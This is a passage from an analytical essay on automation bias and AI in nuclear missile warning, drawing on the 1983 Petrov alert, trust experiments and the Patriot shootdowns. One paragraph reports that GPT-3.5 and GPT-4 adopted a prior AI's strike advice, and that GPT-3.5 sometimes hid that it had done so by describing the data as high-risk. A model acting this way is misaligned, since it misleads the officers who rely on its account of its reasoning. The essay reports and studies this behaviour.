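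Cadets wrongly followed the AI in 3.9% of the easier rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. The totals behind these figures apparently include rounds in which the AI was right, so the figures understate how often people followed wrong advice. Five easier rounds for each of 702 people, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, gives 1,560 rounds with advice, which is close to the study's total of 1,592. In a separate analysis limited to wrong AI advice, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

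The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice was right or wrong at random whatever the cadets were told, so the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate. Their response would be sensible if testing had found the relevant faults. In 1983, the same response might have led officers to trust a program that had passed its acceptance tests, even though those tests never included the cloud conditions that caused the false alert.

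*AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment much closer to Petrov's situation. The 113 participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two groups also saw an assessment that supposedly came from an AI. After each of the first four crises, everyone learned whether North Korea had launched.

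In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a strike. One group had previously seen the AI perform reliably, while another had seen it badly overestimate the risk once.

| Group | People | Ordered a strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 34 | 3 (8.8%) |
| AI reliable in the first four crises | 35 | 11 (31.4%) |
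| AI clearly wrong in one of the first four | 44 | 4 (9.1%) |

The summary gives only percentages, but these are the only group sizes that fit all three and add up to 113. The main finding therefore rests on eleven people in one group and three in another. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 5 to 41 percentage points. Tao also had no group that received the same advice from a human, so participants might have trusted any adviser with a good record.

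### How closely this resembles a warning bunker

Most participants in these studies were ordinary people with little at stake. In Tao's experiment, 68% reported no significant relevant expertise. The cadets had military training, but their reward for taking part was a bonus worth 0.1% of their course points.

The cadets' better results are also hard to attribute to that training, because they took the test three years after the public did and were all American, while the public sample covered nine countries. They also got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public. The gap in test results remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, but they did not control for nationality.

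Tao notes that people who normally save effort by trusting a machine may think harder when a mistake could start a war. But stress and time pressure can make it harder to think independently. Tao's participants had seen the AI perform well four times, whereas a warning officer might have seen a machine perform well for years. The participants could also read all the AI's data, which would be impossible with a system that analysed thousands of signals at once.

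Tao's participants also had a different role from Petrov's. They had to order a nuclear strike, which most people would be very reluctant to do on a machine's advice. Petrov only had to report an attack, and he could have told himself that someone above him would make the final decision, so a false alert is easier to accept at his level than at the top. In the easier rounds of the aircraft experiments, participants could also compare the advice with a clear picture, while the crew at Serpukhov-15 had a visual picture that might not have shown even a real missile.

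The experiments make it plausible that a trusted program would have kept some officers from voicing doubts, but they can't show how many. The 31% in Tao's experiment could be too high or too low for trained crews.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members. The Army Research Laboratory reported that such friendly-fire incidents made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, which is consistent with two engagements out of eleven.

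A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, investigated Patriot's performance. Its full report is classified, but SpaceNews describes the published summary. The task force found that the Patriot systems had too much autonomy, which probably contributed to the shootdowns, and that their crews should have had a larger role in choosing targets. It also blamed poor aircraft identification systems and the inability to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

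Training had made the problem worse. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". This resembles the lumberjack effect, although the Army's choice of training was a cause as well as the automation.

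Horowitz and Kahn add that normal practice in Patriot units favoured the automatic settings, so an operator who used them may have had no personal bias towards machines. Kahn and colleagues also distinguish such bias from procedures that require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. If Petrov's protocol gave priority to computer readouts, it had a similar fault.

The Patriot case illustrates dangerous dependence on automation better than it illustrates people ignoring evidence in front of them. The crews lacked data from other sensors, so they had little evidence to weigh against the machine's identification. They also controlled the weapons, so a mistake could kill people immediately. Petrov had a visual monitor, a reason for doubt based on the size of the attack, and several levels of command above him.

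### When people reject good advice

Other military experiments have found the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have reason to rely on it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, using a close replica of a real AI system for selecting targets. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage.

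This is better evidence about soldiers than a public survey, but the officers were deciding whether to attack someone. Their caution might not extend to a duty officer deciding what to report. Such caution might matter more among leaders whom an AI was advising to retaliate, and it could partly protect them from acting on a false alert that an officer had passed on.

Studies of military attitudes and behaviour also suggest that officers don't accept AI automatically. Lushenko (2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when humans kept some control and when there was international oversight. These stated attitudes may not predict behaviour during an alarm. The Australian Army Research Centre observed people making moral decisions in realistic simulations and found that they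 may give an AI system's data no weight.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of the easier rounds and the public in 45%. These figures are probably too high. About half of the advice was correct, so 229 rejections in the cadets' 516 rounds would mean they rejected almost 90% of the correct advice. Since they got 77% right in practice, the AI must often have agreed with an answer they had already given. The study apparently counts keeping that answer as a rejection. Kahn and colleagues caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

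People can die when a crew overrides a correct machine verdict. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. A crew under similar stress in 1983 could have ignored a correct machine verdict of "probable reflection" if they already believed that an attack had begun.

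Repeated false alerts can also lead officers to neglect the alerts themselves. If Oko had raised one a month, as in the earlier example, an officer with five years there would have known of 60 false alerts and no real attacks. He could have dismissed them all without looking and been right every time. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a system after seeing it fail, even though it was usually very reliable.

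Officers who dismissed the siren out of habit would have been right on 26 September, but they would also have dismissed a real attack. A better filter would make officers less likely to dismiss the siren out of habit, but more likely to believe a rare false alert. Engineers can't avoid this trade-off just by making the system more reliable, because both neglect and excessive trust depend partly on what officers have learned to expect.

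### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Describing a program's uncertainty can affect how people use its advice. In Kahn and colleagues' study, describing how the adviser had been tested made a clear difference to the cadets but almost none to comparable members of the public. A display of uncertainty is therefore more likely to help people who have learned how to interpret it. The displayed uncertainty must also be accurate, because a classifier that was overconfident about unfamiliar signals would still have given the reflected sunlight a high score.

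Raw data helps only if officers use it. Tao's participants could see all 25 indicators, yet nearly a third of those with a trusted AI ordered a strike that the indicators didn't support. Officers at NORAD in 1979 had more reason to check the raw data because they knew what an attack should look like in it. At Serpukhov-15, a display showing whether each bright spot was climbing would have been more useful than a stream of unprocessed infrared readings.

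Explanations can make people more willing to accept a machine's advice. In *Black Box Warfare*, they reduced aversion to the algorithm and led participants to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully, but the abstract doesn't report whether participants got better at rejecting wrong recommendations. Kahn and colleagues warn that overly simple or demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. They favour designs that make users check the output independently. In slides for NASA, Wickens is more optimistic about transparency, arguing that it can improve people's response to a failure without sacrificing the benefits of automation.

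Training in which people see the AI fail has the largest measured effect in these studies. Tao's participants who had seen the AI fail once ordered strikes about as rarely as those without AI. This training would be cheap to provide in a simulator. But the AI was wrong in Tao's only test crisis, so the experiment couldn't show whether the training also made people reject correct warnings. A missile-warning exercise should mix simulated attacks with false alerts and count missed attacks as well as false reports of attack.

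The Patriot investigations support more training but don't measure its effect. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the Army Research Laboratory recommended giving operators more effective control and re-examining how much expertise the crews needed. Both recommendations are sensible, but greater control would help little if the crews lacked independent information or the time to use it.

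A second assessment can help if it doesn't share the first one's mistake. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested this in simulated air traffic control by combining a more advanced aid with a simpler one that highlighted aircraft. When the advanced aid failed, the simpler one could help people if it still worked. When both failed, participants were worse at noticing the problem, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting. Similarly, adding a second program to check Oko's alerts could have been worse than having none if it missed the same errors as the first.

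A second AI that can see the first one's verdict may simply adopt it. Tao also gave the crises to two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model ordered a strike in the fifth crisis. With advice from a previously reliable AI, GPT-3.5 ordered one in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of those nine runs, GPT-3.5 didn't mention the advice and instead described the warning data as high-risk. An officer reading those explanations would have mistaken the copied verdict for an independent one.

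The second assessor, whether a person or a program, should therefore record a judgement before seeing the first verdict. Participants in the aircraft experiments answered before seeing the advice and usually kept their original answer, but no group saw the advice first, so it's unclear how much the order helped. At Serpukhov-15, the siren and the red screen would have influenced everyone in the room. A person at another post could have received the visual picture without the word "launch" and telephoned an answer before Petrov had to give his.

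## What the case implies for AI in missile warning

Engineers could now build a far better second program than anyone could in 1983, and the United States is trying to buy one. Public documents give more detail about what such programs should do than about what they already do, so readers can easily mistake a contract or a speech for evidence of a working system.

### What is in service and what is only planned

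The best-documented recent addition to American missile warning is FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), ground software that processes data from infrared satellites. In September 2025 Space Operations Command, part of the US Space Force, accepted its second instalment for use by the warning squadron at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. The command says FORGE improves speed, accuracy and resistance to cyberattack, and Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, says it also extends tracking. Ordinary software could do all this, so the announcements are not evidence that AI is already separating missiles from clouds. Space Systems Command's *USSF strengthens Missile Warning Mission with FORGE Enterprise OPIR solution effort award* describes a prototype agreement for a later stage that would expand the ground processing.

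One American project uses machine learning on the problem Oko failed to solve. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that Northrop Grumman was developing software in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. A hand-written rule in 1983 would have needed two of those measurements, speed and altitude, to detect that the bright spots over Montana weren't climbing. Agahi says the software could help operators if it succeeds, but doesn't describe it as already in use.

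In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a much more ambitious tool. It would combine video, satellite images and radar with classified intelligence reports, and issue alerts with confidence scores (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). It should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts could go to an analyst who takes part in each decision, to a person who supervises the process, or straight into automated workflows.

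The tool would normally take in 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, about a quarter of the raw data that Oko apparently transmitted. Modern sensors collect far more than Oko did, so the tool would probably work mainly on detections already made by other software. If that software mistook a cloud for a rocket, the tool's input would already contain the error. The tool could still receive raw images of a suspicious event, since the specification allows bursts of up to five gigabytes. Its confidence score could also combine sensor data with intelligence reports, and the two are better kept separate for the reasons given earlier.

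Senior American officers also want AI in Golden Dome, the planned national missile defence, chiefly to speed up decisions, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. Space Systems Command calls for AI to link tracking satellites with interceptors, and plans to demonstrate space-based interceptors by 2028. The argument for speed is stronger here than in nuclear retaliation. An interceptor has about three minutes to hit a Minuteman-like missile while the missile's engine burns, and firing at a cloud by mistake might waste only the interceptor. But the same quick alerts could also reach the people advising a president on retaliation, for whom a mistake would be much worse than a delay.

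Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, has said that the Pentagon is integrating AI as it modernises its nuclear forces and communications (Salem, *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*). He was describing the whole programme, so his statement doesn't establish that AI now assesses missile warnings.

The sensors are changing too. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported in October that the Space Force had retired the last two DSP satellites and was preparing to field a new warning system. A classifier trained on recordings from the old sensors might flag ordinary clouds as anomalies in data from the new ones.

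### Russia and China

Since 2015 Russia has launched six Tundra satellites, the space-based part of EKS, its successor to Oko. *Early warning*, a status page from the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, lists four that may have been working in January 2026. Four should be able to watch every likely launch area continuously, but reliable detection would probably take the full constellation of ten.

Even the figure of four is uncertain. At the end of 2025, orbital data suggested that only one satellite still worked, because the others had stopped making regular orbit corrections. That would have been a clear sign of failure for an Oko satellite, which had to hold its orbit precisely to keep the missile fields in view at the Earth's edge. Tundra satellites apparently don't need that view. All four began shifting west together around September 2025, which looks more like a planned manoeuvre than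 four separate failures.

Hendrickx traces the Tundra telescope to a 1980s design that could have detected launches against any background. This counts against Postol's inference that the new satellites still depend on the grazing view. But looking down makes the satellites rely more heavily on software to filter out sunlit clouds, as DSP did.

Hendrickx also thinks Tundra satellites can do much of their processing on board, which would let operators advise the leadership faster. In 1983 the raw signal went to Serpukhov-15, which now serves the Tundra satellites. If a satellite sends down only the results of that processing, the officers there have less to check than Petrov's crew did. Russia keeps the software secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it uses machine learning.

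With so few satellites, Russia depends heavily on its radars, and their condition is also partly unknown. *Early warning* lists both radars at Armavir, in southern Russia, as operational. But Ukrainian drones attacked the site in May 2024 and apparently damaged both, so if these radars detect no missiles, that might not be evidence that none are coming.

Less is public about China. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe infrared satellites and large radars that would support launch on warning. Chinese military researchers also study the detection problem. NUDT-MIRSDT, one of the infrared datasets discussed earlier, is named after the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the armed forces. But this is evidence only of research, and China does not disclose what software its warning centres run or whether any of it drafts assessments for commanders.

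### The arguments for and against

Agahi, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes three ways AI could reduce false alerts. It could filter out tracks that don't behave like missiles, compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and spot unusual sensor readings that indicate a malfunction.

The first two could have helped in 1983, but the third probably could not, because Oko's sensor was working. A sensor check would also have missed the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, since those errors arose in computers downstream of the sensors. A fault detector would have to cover the whole path from the satellite to the display.

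Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI could give leaders longer to decide and to calm a crisis because it can recognise patterns faster than people. How much longer depends on what causes the delay. Software can't make a radar detect missiles beyond the horizon or make a missile rise sooner above the air that hides it. If a real attack takes 30 minutes to arrive, cutting the processing from one minute to two seconds gives leaders about one more minute. The gain could be much larger when the alert is false. A check on whether the spots were climbing should have raised doubts about Oko's alert within about half a minute, whereas the radars needed at least a quarter of an hour.

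Leaders benefit from that time only if their procedures let them use it. But Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that present systems could amplify human blind spots, speed up escalation and overload decision-makers with information. An enemy with equally fast tools could also act sooner, and officials who know that an assessment takes seconds might expect a decision almost as quickly.

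Messmer also worries about errors, because there are few data from nuclear crises. A system trained on other events may misread a crisis, and its operators may have neither the time nor the information to challenge it. Messmer contrasts neural networks with rule-based systems, which reach the same decision whenever they follow the same rules. But consistency would not have helped in 1983, because a consistent program would have reported the same reflection as a missile every time. A trained network can usually be set up to give repeatable answers too, but finding out why it gave them is harder.

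The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* cites that problem in its case for stricter oversight. It argues that the opacity of large models can let exploits spread unnoticed, and it lists confabulation, the production of plausible falsehoods, among the risks to evaluate. Confabulation matters most for a program that writes summaries for commanders, because it could invent a radar report. A plume classifier that outputs one number can't do that, though its number can be badly wrong.

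Agahi adds that AI may lack the political context needed to decide whether a launch is a threat, and that officers may rely on it too much. Agahi cites the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. Choosing targets is a different task from recognising an attack, so the strike is weak evidence of how often a warning program would fail. It does show that people can act on bad information even when they are formally in charge.

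Neither advocates nor critics of AI in missile warning offer a measured rate of false alerts or misses for such a system. Advocates argue mainly from what the tools should be able to do, and critics from analogies and known weaknesses of AI. Tests of small-target detectors and experiments on trust provide some of the missing evidence, but none measured a trained warning crew and its software together.

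### Six requirements from one false alert

The 1983 alert suggests some requirements that don't depend on settling this argument. Each has a cost.

| Requirement | Failure it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Note known sources of error beside the alert | Petrov had no physical explanation for a strong signal from working equipment | Officers may ignore frequent notes, and an attacker may time a strike to trigger them |
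| List which sensors should have seen an attack by now, and whether they work | Early radar silence could look reassuring although it meant nothing | Every sensor must keep reporting its condition, and a stolen list would reveal the gaps |
| Report unfamiliarity separately from the chance of attack | Oko gave its highest rating to a signal that it had misclassified | Officers have another number to interpret, and a real attack may also look unfamiliar |
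| Keep the raw data visible | The word "launch" did not show what the sensor had measured | Satellites must transmit more, and crews must learn to read it |
| Preserve an independent path | Many checks on one satellite's data could share one error | A second team and system cost money, and disagreements take time |
| Test on rare natural events | The software had apparently not faced the same lighting and cloud before | Engineers need years of recordings and may still miss the next cause |

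A single confidence score would combine the chance of an attack with how familiar the signal is to the program. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, Petrov's console showed a "3", the highest reliability rating, which made him suspicious because the system should not have been able to reach that level under the conditions. Few officers would know their equipment well enough to draw that conclusion. A display that read "resembles a launch, but brighter than any recorded launch" would give every officer the same clue.

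Oko's satellites sent everything to the ground. A satellite could instead process its images on board and transmit a small clip of raw data around each detection. Suppose that a clip covers 64 by 64 pixels at 12 bits each, with one frame every four seconds for three minutes. That is 45 frames and about 2.2 megabits, which Oko's link could have carried in less than a fifth of a second. An officer or a different program could then check whether the spot was climbing. If the satellite failed to detect a missile, there would be no clip of it, so engineers would also need occasional full images.

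An independent path for checking warnings is the hardest to protect, because sensor fusion combines the data from all the sensors. After the 1980 false alarms, NORAD began comparing its messages with the direct sensor displays, but this check works only while those displays exist.

A second satellite may not be independent enough to check the first. Chatham House writes that Petrov checked readings from other Oko satellites and found that they matched the alert. The other accounts of that night lack this detail, and it may be a mistake. If it is true, either the sunlight reached more than one satellite or the shared software misread different signals in the same way. Neither error would have affected radars.

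Testing on rare events takes more examples than one might expect. If a program handles *n* independent reflections without a mistake, the highest error rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a program correctly classifies 20 out of 20 reflections, its error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit down to 1% takes about 300 reflections without a mistake. These must be separate events, so 300 images of the same cloud wouldn't be enough. The test must also include real rockets, because otherwise a program could pass by calling everything a reflection. Space launches provide more than 200 examples a year, but each usually involves one rocket from a known site. A program could learn to recognise the site instead of the plume and then miss a launch from somewhere else.

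Chatham House also recommends encouraging duty officers to question the system's output and bringing people with different expertise into the process, though it accepts that differing perspectives might slow a decision in a crisis. Its other suggestion, programming the number of missiles into the algorithm, has the weaknesses described earlier, and Chatham House itself warns that programmers can't foresee every outcome.

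### May AI question an alert but never confirm it?

One way to limit the danger of trusting a second program is to let it only add reasons to doubt an alert. It could attach a note such as "not climbing" or "possible reflection", but it could never display "attack confirmed" or cancel the alert. If such a program had made the same mistake as Oko, it would have displayed no message, so Petrov would not have seen a second system report the missiles as real.

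The rule also means that an enemy or saboteur who deceived the program might make a real attack look doubtful but could not use the program to make a false one look certain. That suits a country whose forces can survive an attack and retaliate later. It is riskier for a country that plans to launch on warning, because doubt during a real attack could use up the time it needs to launch.

The weakness is that officers can learn something from the program's silence. Suppose that the chance of an attack is 50% before the check and that the program wrongly questions 1% of real attacks. Bayes' rule then gives these figures:

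| Share of false alerts the program questions | Chance of attack if it questions the alert | Chance of attack if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 52% |
| 34% | 3% | 60% |
| 90% | 1% | 91% |
| 99% | 1% | 99% |

If a program catches nearly every false alert, an alert it doesn't flag serves as confirmation of an attack, whatever the designers intended. To keep the absence of a flag from raising the chance of an attack above 60%, the designers would have to let the program miss about two-thirds of false alerts, which would defeat its purpose.

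The table also assumes that this alert resembles the false alerts used to measure the program. If the alert had an unfamiliar cause, the program's failure to flag it could be almost meaningless, while officers still took it to mean a 91% chance of attack. A sun-angle check with a narrow limit would have failed to flag the 1983 alert in this way.

A better display would list what the program had tested instead of showing nothing when it had no objection. Neither "movement: not enough data" nor "movement: climbing" is an objection, but they mean very different things. The second comes close to confirming an attack, so a strict version of the rule would hide the most useful fact on the screen. A looser version seems preferable. The program could report measurements that point either way, but people would still make the overall judgment, and no one could cite the absence of a warning note as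 the reason for reporting an attack.

Training could support that restriction. Exercises should include false alerts to which the program adds no note. Otherwise officers will learn from years of drills that an alert without a note is always real.

### What counts as reliable data

The harm from a mistaken verdict depends on how leaders plan to respond. If they wait for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch, as Podvig believes Soviet leaders would have, a program that wrongly confirms an attack can cause alarm and perhaps a preliminary command. The same error can start a war if leaders launch on warning.

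Russia's published doctrine allows for the more dangerous case. Its 2020 and 2024 texts both permit nuclear use after "reliable data" on a missile launch, which Podvig reads as clearly including launch on warning. The passages he quotes do not define what makes data reliable. Two sensors of different kinds might be enough, or a senior officer's judgement, or a high score from a computer. A figure of 99% from an AI system would be an easy answer to that question, whatever the figure measured.

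Podvig doubts that the wording reveals Russia's preferred plan. A public statement can be meant to make an attacker less certain, and the considerations that led the Soviet Union to wait have not changed. The sparse satellite constellation gives Russia another reason to wait.

The new satellites are another reason to wait for confirmation. Hendrickx describes a secondary instrument on them, Balka, whose detectors match those that Russia's navigation satellites use to look for nuclear explosions. If Balka does the same job, it could help provide the confirmation that Soviet procedure required, and a reflection from a cloud would be very unlikely to produce a false one.

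According to Podvig, Soviet planners in the 1980s considered having a reserve command post send the launch order automatically after nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. The documents show that the idea lacked support, and the system never operated that way. Even this proposal required more evidence than a satellite alert.

### What promises of human control cover

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Messmer wants every nuclear-armed state to join that agreement or at least make the same promise on its own.

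The agreement covers the final decision but not the software that informs it. The Soviet system of September 1983 would have complied, because people held every position from Petrov's desk to the political leadership and no computer could order a launch. The danger came from a program that gave those people a false warning of incoming missiles.

The Biden administration had gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers decision support, but the promise allows AI to filter the data, combine the sensors and draft the assessment as long as a person takes part. It sets no requirements for what that person must be able to see or how long they must have, so an officer who approves a confidence score two seconds after it appears would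 satisfy it.

A commitment on missile warning could be more specific. A government could promise that no alert would go to its leaders on a machine's assessment alone, that an officer would see the sensor data behind each alert, and that a separate team would check it whenever time allowed. Other countries could not easily verify these promises without inspecting secret software. But a government could adopt all three without waiting for an agreement, since a false alert in its own system endangers its own people first.
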